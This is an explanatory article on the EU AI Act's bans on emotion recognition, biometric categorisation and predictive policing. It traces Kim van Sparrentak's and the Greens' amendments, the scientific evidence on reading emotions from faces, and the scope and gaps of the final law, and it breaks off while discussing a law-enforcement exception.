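# Kim van Sparrentak and the EU AI Act's bans on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing

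## Van Sparrentak's role and how the bans became law

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by the harm they might do and, in Article 5, bans a short list of practices. Three of the bans concern emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing. Emotion recognition systems infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as the face, voice or gait. Biometric categorisation systems use the same kind of data to group people, for instance by race or sexual orientation. Predictive policing means analysing data to forecast who will offend or where crime will occur. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it left all three legal. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament proposed banning them in June 2022, and the law now in force bans each of them in part.

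Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament for the party GroenLinks, was one of the Greens' two negotiators on the AI Act. In the committee handling a bill, a rapporteur leads the work and every other political group appoints a shadow rapporteur to negotiate with the rapporteur. The AI Act had two lead committees, each with its own rapporteur: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for the internal market committee, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for the civil liberties committee. Van Sparrentak was the Greens' shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, was their shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee. His committee normally deals with policing and surveillance, so the bans were at least as much in his field as in hers.

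### What lies below a ban

Uses that Article 5 does not ban may still be regulated by the Act. High-risk systems, the next tier down, are legal, but their providers must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Organisations using these systems have duties too. Annex III lists most high-risk uses. Below this tier, some systems carry only a duty to inform people. Whoever runs an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system must tell those exposed to it, with exceptions for detecting crime. Both sets of duties can apply to the same system. For example, a shop that uses cameras to read its customers' moods is outside the final ban on emotion recognition, but it runs a high-risk system and must tell the customers.

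The final law also exempts a system listed in Annex III if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Van Sparrentak seems to have meant this exemption when she complained about an extra filter that she said would not exist without industry lobbying. She made the complaint in Computable's *Europarlementariër Kim van Sparrentak (GroenLinks)*, an interview given shortly after the final negotiations. The exemption does not apply to any system that does profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. A police tool that scores individuals therefore does not qualify.

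The scope of the bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation also depends on what counts as biometric data. EU data protection law defines it as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. The Commission copied that definition into its proposal, which left a gap. A camera can detect a frown, or a sensor a raised pulse, without producing data that could identify the person, so the maker of such a system could argue that it used no biometric data.

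The Greens wanted to close the gap by adding a second term. Parltrack's public listing of Sergey Lagodinsky's work on the bill, *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)*, includes their amendment to recital 7, which introduced "biometrics-based data" for cases where the data "may not, of itself, confirm the unique identification of an individual". Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 had a close equivalent, "biometric-based data". The final Act dropped the second term but also removed the identification requirement from the first, defining biometric data as personal data resulting from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This gave the Greens most of what they wanted. The definition is still limited to personal data, however, while Parliament's extra term had covered data of this kind whether or not it was personal.

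### From four bans to eight

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 banned manipulation by techniques people cannot perceive, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with broad exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It classed police tools for predicting offences or detecting a suspect's emotional state as high-risk. For most other emotion recognition, and for biometric categorisation, it required that the people exposed to the system be informed.

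Van Sparrentak reacted the same day. In Greens/EFA's *Commission proposal on AI good first step* (2021), she said that the text "lacks bite in crucial places" and asked for bans on manipulation by social media platforms and on surveillance of workers, as well as certification for every high-risk application. She named none of the three uses, though surveillance of workers might include emotion recognition in an office. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, came closer to naming them in the same release when he attacked "profiling and behavioural prediction technology in our public spaces".

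Others had put forward all three ideas, in more specific terms, before the Greens tabled their amendments. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities jointly called for bans on AI that infers emotions, with narrow exceptions, and on AI that uses biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. That October Parliament passed a non-binding resolution, drafted by the Bulgarian Social Democrat Petar Vitanov, opposing police use of AI to predict the behaviour of individuals or groups from past data.

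One of them was already in Benifei and Tudorache's draft, the European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2022), dated 20 April 2022. In *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act*, the digital rights organisation Access Now welcomed the draft's ban on individual risk assessment for predictive policing but criticised the absence of bans on emotion recognition and on predictive policing aimed at places and groups. The Greens' amendments, dated 13 June 2022, addressed those omissions. They were a small share of the amendments that the two committees debated on 30 June, which Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, put at some 3,000.

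The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022. It extended the ban on social scoring to private companies but did not add any of the three bans. Parliament would therefore have to persuade the governments to accept each ban, and their police forces were among the likely users of the systems in question.

Parliament first had to agree on its own position. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) was the reluctant partner, though it mainly disagreed over facial recognition. Three Swedish members of the group, including Arba Kokalari, had proposed deleting the Commission's ban on live facial recognition. In the June 2023 plenary debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Axel Voss, a German member who had negotiated on the bill, said that many of the proposals were driven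 by fear and left the project unbalanced. He and his two usual co-signatories, Deirdre Clune and Eva Maydell, had not proposed any new bans.

The committees responded by voting on facial recognition separately. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), dated 8 May, places most of Article 5 in compromise 11 and the rules on biometric identification in compromise 11A, so that the EPP could contest the second without bringing down the first. On 11 May the committees adopted the whole report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. On 14 June the plenary adopted Parliament's position, which included all three bans. The EPP's attempt there to reopen exceptions for live facial recognition failed, and the position passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the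 European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

The trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, began that evening and ended on 8 December 2023. Computable reported that the last round took 38 hours and that ninety people had to agree. The resulting Article 5 contained eight bans. It is now illegal to use emotion recognition at work or in education, biometric categorisation that infers certain sensitive traits, or predictive policing that assesses individuals by profiling or personality alone. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, lists all three as "partially banned". Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Act entered into force that August.

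The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the penalties since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). Holla's *The AI Act explained* (2025), a Dutch law firm's guide, notes that an organisation may face enforcement even if it used a banned system unknowingly. The threat is weaker for public authorities, including police forces subject to the predictive policing ban, because each member state decides whether and how far to fine its own.

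On 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, the Commission published guidelines on how to interpret them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But companies and regulators have little other guidance until cases reach the Court. The law firm Freshfields observes that applying Article 5 still requires a case-by-case assessment.

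### The general clause

The Greens had also sought to do more than lengthen the list of bans. Their amendment 1155 would have opened Article 5 with a new paragraph banning any AI that harms "the essence of any fundamental right". Amendment 1346 would have created a power to extend the list of bans later. The Greens gave their reasoning in a related change to recital 15, listed by Parltrack, which stated that uses that interfere with the essence of fundamental rights "should in any case be prohibited" and that the Commission should keep the lists of banned and high-risk systems under constant review.

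Article 5 is a closed list, so it doesn't prohibit anything the list omits. The company with the mood-reading camera checks whether the ban covers shops, finds that it covers only workplaces and education, and moves on to the high-risk duties. Under a general clause, it would also have had to decide whether reading customers' faces damages the core of their right to privacy or dignity, and a regulator or court could have disagreed years later.

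The word "essence" comes from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which permits limits on rights only if they respect the essence of those rights. The Charter mainly binds public bodies, but Amendment 1155 would have applied the same test to private developers, without requiring legislators to foresee each harmful product.

The clause might not have caught much, though, because the Court of Justice has set a high threshold for violating the essence of a right. In 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, it struck down a law that required the mass retention of phone and internet records, but found the essence of the right to privacy intact because the law did not reach the content of messages. A year later, in *Schrems*, it held that giving authorities generalised access to that content did violate the essence. If storing nearly everyone's call records does not violate it, a camera that guesses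 at customers' moods probably doesn't either. The clause would have been most effective as a deterrent, but developers could fairly object that they risked fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover without knowing in advance what it banned.

Neither amendment got its own vote. When a committee adopts a compromise, the amendments it replaces "fall", and the European Parliament's voting list shows both 1155 and 1346 falling with compromise 11. The Greens had used paragraph 1a for a power to extend the list of bans. Parliament's 2023 text instead used that paragraph to say that the bans do not affect prohibitions that already exist under other EU law, and a version of that sentence survives in the final Act. The Commission must review the list every year and report to Parliament and the Council, but it cannot add a ban by itself, because that requires a new law. It can add uses to Annex III by delegated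 act, a faster procedure in which Parliament and the Council can only object.

### Whose bans were they?

In the European Parliament's voting list, Van Sparrentak is the first signatory and Lagodinsky the second on five Green amendments: the general clause, the power to extend the list, and the bans on the three uses (1289, 1295 and 1318). Alexandra Geese and Alviina Alametsä signed all five. The Pirates Marcel Kolaja and Patrick Breyer also signed 1295, 1318 and 1346, and Tineke Strik signed 1318. Parltrack files amendments by member, so someone who finds these under Lagodinsky's name there might take them for his alone.

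Van Sparrentak's place at the top of the list is weak evidence of who drafted what. Her name also comes first, followed by Lagodinsky's, on the group's amendments on the Act's scope, general principles and high-risk classification, which looks like a convention between the two shadow rapporteurs. She certainly put her name to the bans as one of the group's two negotiators. The group proposed fifteen new points for the list in Article 5, which also covered uses beyond these three.

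Members of other groups also proposed new bans. When the voting list marks one amendment as falling if another passes, the two are usually alternatives on the same point. Each of the three Green bans had at least one such alternative. Members of the Left had alternatives to 1295 and 1318, and Rob Rooken, a Dutch conservative, had one to 1289 and another to 1295. Benifei himself co-signed three of the new bans that Vitanov and other Social Democrats tabled. Liberals led by Svenja Hahn tabled an amendment identical to the one new ban in the rapporteurs' draft. The Danish liberal Karen Melchior, who signed several proposals for new bans, says on her website that she too "campaigned heavily" against predictive policing, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

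Lagodinsky still claimed the credit for the group. In Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), issued on the day of the June vote, he listed bans on mass surveillance, on AI that recognises emotions, gender or sexual orientation, and on predictive policing. He said that none had been in the Commission's proposal and that they were "a big win for our group". He gave the Greens too much credit for the predictive policing ban, which the rapporteurs had proposed two months before the Greens tabled theirs. He was also slightly wrong about the Commission's proposal, which did contain a ban on live facial recognition, though one with many loopholes.

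In the same release, Van Sparrentak instead welcomed rules for models like ChatGPT and said that AI should not work "for surveillance states or tech capitalism". She credited the group with the environmental provisions.

The statement from Greens/EFA (2024) on Parliament's approval of the final law followed the same pattern. Lagodinsky again took credit for the bans, which now covered only "emotions surveillance of students and employees" and "certain instances" of predictive policing or categorisation. Van Sparrentak spoke of protection against discrimination and surveillance, and of the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. She said people would "never again stand empty handed against a computer". The scandal is relevant to automated suspicion in general, but a tax office's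 fraud checks are very different from the predictive policing that Article 5 bans.

She was blunter with Computable, saying that the law had been considerably watered down and that the big technology companies must be very pleased. The interview lists emotion recognition at work or school and predictive policing among the banned practices, but in the journalist's words. She blamed an industry lobby of unprecedented size, an explanation that fits the high-risk filter better than the bans. In the plenary debate, Benifei described pressure over surveillance from interior ministers, and he named Italy's. Tudorache said in the same debate, "We don’t want predictive policing in the European Union, full stop." A few minutes earlier, according to the European Parliament's record, Benifei had described the emotion recognition ban as applying in "some contexts". Both rapporteurs were presenting the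 bans as Parliament's own, and judging by the amendments, that is a fairer description than Lagodinsky's.

### The 2026 amendment

The Act changed again before all of it had taken effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of simplifications called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the same two committees handled it. The European Parliament's committee report lists the rapporteurs as Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, and Arba Kokalari, who four years earlier had wanted to delete the ban on live facial recognition.

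Van Sparrentak signed amendment 175, a Green proposal to ban "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The amended Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, from 2 December 2026, bans AI for this purpose and for generating child sexual abuse material. The Act's closed list of banned practices can therefore be extended, and fairly quickly when there is political will. This addition took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to the law's entry into force.

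For emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing, the amendment's more important change was to delay the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the distinction that negotiators drew in 2023 between banned and high-risk uses matters more than they intended. Employers have been banned from using AI to read their staff's emotions since February 2025, but shops that do the same to their customers do not yet have to meet any of the high-risk duties.

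## Emotion recognition: from a near-total ban to workplaces and schools

Emotion recognition systems infer people's emotions from their bodies and behaviour, since no instrument measures an emotion directly. A camera, microphone or other sensor records a face, a voice, a pulse or the rhythm of someone's typing. Software then extracts features from the recording, compares them with patterns that its developers have linked to particular emotions, and outputs a label, often with a score for intensity.

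The most common research tools for recognising emotion in faces take their features from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of 46 muscle movements. Sadness, for example, typically corresponds to raised inner eyebrows, a lowered brow and downturned corners of the mouth. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026) describes how the tools use only part of this catalogue. Version 8 of FaceReader, one of the most widely used, detects 20 of the 46 movements and sorts faces into six emotions and a neutral state. Other tools detect a different subset and use different labels, so two products can give different results for the same face. Voice tools follow the same steps but use pitch, loudness and tempo instead of muscle movements.

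### What a face reveals about a feeling

Software can fail to detect facial movements accurately. In the 2017 EmotioNet Challenge, a contest for programs that detect these movements, accuracy on everyday images fell below 83 per cent, while such programs can exceed 90 per cent on well-lit, posed faces. Better cameras and more training data can narrow that gap, but they help less with inferring emotion from those movements, because detecting a scowl does not establish what it means.

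The main scientific review of that step is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019). They tested the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a facial expression reliable and specific enough to identify the emotion. They examined research on how people move their faces during emotional episodes and what observers read into faces. The Waisman Center (2019), where one of the five authors works, said the review covered more than 1,000 published findings.

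The review's central numbers come from a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, which covered 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In a typical study, researchers showed people something meant to evoke an emotion and recorded their faces. The expected expression appeared in an average of 22 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measured emotion averaged 0.31. Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but conclude that the link is too weak to justify inferring a person's emotional state from the face.

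A useful system must also avoid detecting anger in people who are not angry, but most of the studies did not report how often an expression appeared without the associated emotion. Barrett told the Waisman Center that people scowl about 25 per cent of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when concentrating. Suppose, for illustration, that employees are angry a tenth of the time and scowl a tenth of the time when they are not. In 1,000 observations, they would scowl in 25 of the 100 when they are angry and in 90 of the other 900, so only about one scowl in five would come from an angry person.

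As its authors acknowledge, the review is limited by the lack of an objective test for emotions. Most studies compared faces with people's own reports or with a researcher's assumption about what a stimulus would evoke, and some of the mismatch may come from errors in those measures. Developers have the same problem because they need somebody's judgement of the emotion to label their training data.

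Newer evidence is mixed. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (2025) reports that over 75 per cent of spontaneous expressions do not fit the textbook pattern, but that figure comes from the same meta-analysis and so adds no independent support. The review also reports that software typically classifies spontaneous expressions correctly 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 15 to 65 per cent for human observers. Software may therefore read faces no worse than a supervisor does, but it would still be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time.

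The most favourable result for emotion recognition is in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), which used 2,185 evocative videos and participants in North America, Europe and Japan. People's facial reactions very accurately predicted the average feeling each video evoked, and facial movements had largely the same meaning across these cultures, but individuals varied a great deal. A film studio could use such averages to test a trailer on a thousand viewers, but an employer could not rely on them to judge one worker. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) raises the possibility that sensitive cameras could detect emotional patterns that people miss. It also summarises studies in which indigenous people named the emotion in a face in their own words, and agreed with other cultures only on how pleasant and intense it was.

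The AI Act draws on this research. Recital 44 lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as shortcomings of emotion recognition, the same three that Barrett and colleagues list, in the same order. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also refer to their review. The criticism applies wherever someone uses such a system, and the Greens drafted their ban accordingly.

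### The Greens' text

Amendment 1295 in Parltrack's listing would have banned the sale, deployment and use of emotion recognition systems, except where a private individual used one personally "as an assistive technology". An autistic person, for example, could still have worn glasses that label the expressions of people nearby. The ban would have applied to employers, schools, shops, advertisers and police. Developers could still have built these systems in the EU, but could have sold them there only for personal assistive use.

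Lagodinsky had tabled a looser version, amendment 545, in March 2022 in the legal affairs committee, which gave an opinion on the bill. The amendment exempted all personal use, so a company could have sold an app that tells people whether their date is bored. The June wording would have banned the app unless it served as an aid, for instance for someone with a disability.

Amendment 444 added a recital explaining the reasons. The recital expressed doubt that emotion recognition could "ever function as intended" and stated that, even if it did, it would pose an unacceptable risk to human dignity and freedom of expression, so making a product more accurate would not have exempted it from the ban. The recital allowed exceptions only where developers had demonstrated a scientific basis and clinical validity, involved the affected groups, and respected the rights of everyone likely to be affected,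 including, for the glasses, the people whose faces they read.

Amendment 444, to the recital, mentioned therapeutic tools as a possible exception, but amendment 1295, to the article, would probably have banned a therapist from using the system to analyse patients' faces, because that is not personal use. Recitals guide the interpretation of an article but cannot add an exception to it. The final law was more permissive on medical use than the Greens' proposal.

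### Lie detectors and iBorderCtrl

The Greens tabled a separate amendment, 1329, to ban police, migration, asylum and border authorities from using AI "as polygraphs and similar tools to detect deception, trustworthiness or related characteristics". Deception is not an emotion, so the maker of a lie detector might have argued that amendment 1295 did not apply to it. The Greens' definition of emotion recognition already weakened that argument because it included thoughts, states of mind and intentions, and amendment 1329 removed the doubt for these authorities.

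The accompanying recital, amendment 445, described a "long and unsuccessful history of abuse, misselling, miscarriages of justice and failure". It said the problems were worse in migration, partly because of incorrect cultural assumptions, and mentioned new failings there without naming any.

It probably meant iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard while software analysed small facial movements for signs of lying. This took more inference than ordinary emotion recognition, because the software had to infer a mental state from a movement and then a lie from the mental state. A traveller may be nervous because she is lying or because a border guard is questioning her in a foreign language. Patrick Breyer, who co-signed amendment 1295, sued the EU's research agency for documents on the project, and in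 December 2021 the EU's General Court granted him only partial access.

Amendment 1329 alone might not have stopped iBorderCtrl, which was a trial rather than a working border check. Another Green proposal, amendment 1343, would have banned collecting data to train or test any prohibited system. The final Act instead exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

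### Parliament's four areas and the dispute over police

Parliament's 2023 text, published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), replaced the general ban with a narrower one. Amendment 226 banned AI that infers emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The text no longer covered shops, advertisers or private individuals, and it dropped the separate ban on lie detectors. Within the four areas, however, Parliament's version was stricter than the Greens' because it had no exceptions. Read literally, it would have stopped a blind teacher from using an assistive device to follow the mood of a class.

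Parliament's definition was also slightly broader than the Greens' June definition, which referred only to biometric data. Parliament included the wider term discussed in the previous section, which Lagodinsky's March version had also added, and extended the definition to cover groups as well as individuals.

During the trilogue, Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, two legal scholars at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objected to the police part of this ban. In *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* (2023), they argued that it would deprive police of a means of deterring terrorism and crime. They thought the Commission and the Council had struck the right balance by allowing police to use the technology subject to the duties for high-risk systems. The Council had also exempted police from having to tell people they were using it, because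 suspects who know that a system is reading their emotions may change their behaviour.

They also complained that the Commission's proposal put heavier duties on police than on private companies, and asked why the Commission appeared to trust companies more.

They make a much better case for facial recognition, the article's other subject, than for emotion recognition. Their practical examples, such as finding missing children and searching recorded footage, depend on identifying people. They cite no crime that emotion recognition prevented and do not discuss whether it works. If it often mistakes concentration for anger, police lose little by going without it, and a false alarm could direct them to an innocent person. The complaint about private companies is fair, but it supports restricting companies as much as lifting restrictions on the police. Amendment 1295 would have treated companies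 and police alike.

Vidushi Marda of ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation, and Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had argued for a full ban while the Act was still under negotiation. They pointed to an American programme that began in 2007 and taught airport security officers to spot deception, stress and fear in travellers' behaviour and fleeting expressions. The programme created risks of racial profiling, some of its officers found it unscientific, and the US government's audit office called for cuts to its funding. Because it relied on people, it is evidence against the theory that expressions reveal people's inner states, which many AI products also rely on, but not against any particular product.

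Marda and Jakubowska overstate the science when they write that the 2019 review found no reliable relationship between faces and feelings, since it found a weak one, but their argument about power does not depend on that claim. They argue that people cannot disprove what a system reports about their inner state, and that this matters most where one side already has power over the other, as with employers, police and border guards. A suspect can ask a second expert to examine a fingerprint, but it is much harder to see how she could show that she was not angry.

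### What the final law bans and allows

The final law reflects the argument about power but covers only half of Parliament's list. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission says the ban is limited to these two settings to address the imbalance of power in work and education. But a suspect in custody or an asylum seeker at a border has less power than most employees, so this reasoning does not explain why negotiators dropped policing and border control. The Council's support for police use is the likelier explanation.

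Police and border authorities may therefore use emotion recognition as a high-risk system. Annex III separately lists polygraphs and similar tools for both kinds of authority, so the systems that amendment 1329 would have banned are also high-risk. The Act does not itself authorise their use, which still needs a basis in EU or national law. The high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, so the main limits for now are data protection law and national rules on police powers and criminal procedure. Even when the duties apply, they will not expressly require proof that a face or voice reveals the emotion in question.

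The European Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and an employer may not cite well-being as a reason to monitor staff for stress, burnout or depression. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft or fraud. For example, an employer may measure stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals but may not use the results to assess that person's performance. The medical exception also covers tools that help autistic, blind or deaf employees and students, which preserves much of the Greens' exemption for assistive technology.

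### Hard cases

Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers an AI system that infers an employee's mood from how she types, but not one that infers it from the words of her emails, because words are not biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) itself does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit from the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems, for consistency with the high-risk rules, and the Court of Justice could disagree. A second Greens provision, Amendment 1306, might have covered the email tool. It would have banned AI that could foreseeably be used for constant monitoring at work or in education to detect or deter rule-breaking.

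Recital 18 classes fatigue and pain as physical states, so a system that warns a tired lorry driver is legal. The ban does cover boredom and inattention. The European Commission treats monitoring students' interest and attention as banned, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a similar example in *Prohibited practices*. Drooping eyelids could indicate tiredness or boredom, so a system's legality may depend on the label its developers choose.

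Under the AI Act, a system that infers that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but one that only detects a smile does not. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its presenters smile at the camera. The distinction makes scientific sense because a camera can detect a smile far more reliably than happiness. It also gives employers an obvious way around the ban, because ranking cashiers by their smiles puts much the same pressure on them as ranking them by inferred happiness.

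A call centre may not track its agents' anger through their voices, but it may track its customers' anger, for instance to help agents cope with difficult callers. The European Commission also allows emotion recognition for an agent's own training if the human resources department never sees the results and they cannot affect the agent's job. Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so a company that relies on the Commission's training exception takes a legal risk.

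### One voice tool under three texts

Suppose a company sells a program that labels a speaker's voice as calm, anxious or angry. A bank uses it on its call-centre staff and customers, and a police force uses it on suspects during interviews.

| Person analysed | Greens' amendments, June 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Act in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agent | Banned | Banned | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
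| Customer | Banned | High-risk | High-risk, and the bank must inform the customer |
| Suspect in a police interview | Banned | Banned | High-risk, and police may not have to inform the suspect |

Calls include both the customer's voice and the agent's, so under the final law the bank may analyse the customer's voice only if it does not analyse the agent's. The ban does not seem to stop a manager from ranking agents by how angry their callers sound, because the program infers only the customers' emotions, even though the agents bear the consequences.

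The Greens' text would have banned the program in the police interview under amendment 1295, and also under amendment 1329 if the police used it to judge whether the suspect was lying. Parliament's text banned it because the interview is law enforcement. The final law only bans using it to assess the emotions of the officer asking the questions, because the interview room is the officer's workplace. The police may still use it to assess the suspect's emotions if national law permits.

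## Biometric categorisation: which traits and which users the ban covers

Biometric categorisation uses much the same cameras and microphones as emotion recognition, but it sorts people into groups, usually by lasting traits such as sex, age or ethnic origin. Identification software converts a face into a string of numbers and searches a database of known people for a close match. Categorisation needs no such database because it doesn't need to know who a person is. Developers train categorisation software on images that people have labelled, for instance as "man" or "woman", and it then gives each new face the most likely label. The European Commission gives the example of an advertising display that chooses its adverts by the viewer's age or gender.

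Anonymity does not always protect people from discrimination. A security guard can turn a visitor away because a screen labels her as Roma, even if he doesn't know her name.

### Visible traits and hidden ones

Anyone can check whether a person has red hair or a tattoo, but sexual orientation and political opinion have no agreed outward sign, so software can only guess at them from statistical associations. Campaigners call this "AI physiognomy", after the discredited nineteenth-century practice of reading character from faces. The term appears in Access Now's *Prohibit biometric categorisation in publicly accessible spaces, and any discriminatory biometric categorisation* (2023), which five digital rights groups drafted together. The paper also cites an industry body, the International Biometrics + Identity Association, which said that using facial recognition algorithms to learn about someone's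 characteristics "is not science". This is a notable concession, although the association's members have a commercial reason to distance identification from this sort of guesswork.

A classifier might still guess sexual orientation better than chance. If developers trained one on dating profiles, it could pick up on grooming, glasses or camera angle, and then fail on street footage where nobody is posing. An accurate detector of gay people would be more dangerous than a poor one, because it would be more useful to a blackmailer or a hostile government, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on the software failing. A company also can't defend a system by admitting that it doesn't work, because the Commission's guidelines treat a system as banned if it merely "claims to be capable" of deducing someone's race from their voice.

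The line between visible and hidden traits is also less clear than these examples suggest, because a visible trait can stand in for a hidden one. Access Now warns that even grouping people by hair colour could be a proxy for racial profiling.

### The Greens' text

Amendment 1289, as listed by Parltrack, would have banned the development, sale, deployment and use of biometric categorisation systems, with no list of traits and no exceptions. This was stricter than the Greens' ban on emotion recognition, which left development legal and exempted personal assistive technology. A blind person could therefore have used an app to tell whether someone looked happy, but not to learn that person's approximate age or hair colour.

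Amendment 1041 rewrote the definition. The Commission had given sex, age, hair colour, eye colour, tattoos, ethnic origin and sexual or political orientation as examples of categories, and the Greens added health, mental ability and personality traits. Both lists began with "such as", so the additions clarified the definition more than they extended it. The larger change was the inclusion of "biometrics-based data", the wider term for bodily data that need not identify anyone. Read literally, amendments 1041 and 1289 together would have banned much medical software. A program that sorts heart traces into normal and abnormal, for example, assigns patients to a health category from a physiological signal. The Greens can hardly have intended to ban such software, but amendment 1289 had no exception for it.

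The wider data term probably came from campaigners. Access Now's *Amendments to the AI Acts treatment of biometric categorisation* (2022) had proposed it a month earlier, to cover cases such as software that infers gender from the smell of sweat. The Greens went further on the ban itself than the campaigners' January 2023 paper, which called for a ban on all biometric categorisation in public spaces, workplaces and education, but elsewhere only on categorisation by sensitive or protected traits.

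### Parliament's open list

Parliament's 2023 text kept the second half of the campaigners' request. Amendment 217 banned systems that categorise people by "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics", or by inferring them. A recital listed race and ethnic origin, religion, disability, gender and gender identity, sexual and political orientation, migration or citizenship status, and every other ground of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter, including skin colour and age. The text therefore no longer banned sorting by hair colour, but it still banned the advertising display that guesses ages and software that estimates age to keep children off adult websites.

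The European Parliament made one exception to the ban, for approved therapeutic purposes with the patient's specific informed consent. The same sentence appears in its ban on subliminal manipulation, where it makes more sense. A tool that groups patients by skin colour to help detect cancer is diagnostic, so it is doubtful that "therapeutic" covers it. The three categories that the Greens had added to the definition survived, slightly reworded, in another recital.

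In July 2022, by contrast, the Council's Czech presidency circulated a compromise that took biometric categorisation off the high-risk list, according to Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act*. The negotiators therefore had to reconcile a broad ban with little more than a duty to inform people.

### The closed list in Article 5(1)(g)

The final Act bans biometric categorisation systems that sort people individually to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban covers only these traits, dropping Parliament's general reference to protected traits along with gender, disability, age and migration status. The remaining traits closely follow the list of sensitive data in EU data protection law. This may explain why the Act bans inferring trade union membership from a face, which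 few companies are likely to attempt, but allows systems that label people by sex, which companies already sell.

The data protection list refers to "racial or ethnic origin", whereas Article 5(1)(g) mentions race but not ethnicity. A company might therefore argue that it may categorise people by ethnicity, but the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, uses the word "ethnicity" in its English description of the ban.

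The bigger gap is skin colour. The European Commission reads the Act as banning a system that deduces race from a person's voice, but not one that categorises people by skin or eye colour. A developer could therefore replace the label "Black" with "dark skin" and give its customers nearly the same information. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* raises the general problem that a system can avoid an explicit inference but allow a similar outcome. It treats the system's objective and design as decisive, so a system that labels skin colour could still be banned if its sales brochure promises ethnic profiles.

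The definition of biometric categorisation does not cover clothing. According to the Commission's guidelines, sorting people by the headscarves or crosses they wear does not count, but inferring their religion from their tattoos or faces does and is banned. The Greens' definition probably had the same gap, since a scarf is not a bodily feature.

The ban is also limited to systems that categorise people individually, so it does not cover a system that classifies a whole group without examining anyone in it. The Future of Privacy Forum treats "attribute estimation", such as counting visitors by age or ethnicity, as a group-level use. The Commission's guidelines list it as an example of individual categorisation. The guidelines' view is more convincing, because software cannot count the members of an ethnic group in a crowd without first classifying each face.

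Biometric categorisation by other sensitive traits, such as health, is high-risk. It is less certain whether categorisation by sex is too. Annex III refers to "sensitive or protected" attributes, which could include sex, but the Commission's guidelines tie the category to the list in data protection law, which does not include it. On that reading, a shop that labels its customers as male or female only has to tell them that it does so.

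### Are the police exempt?

Article 5(1)(g) ends with an exception for "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", followed by the words "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". If those words form a separate exception, they exempt the police from the ban. AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) adopts this interpretation and states that the ban "does not apply to law enforcement authorities".

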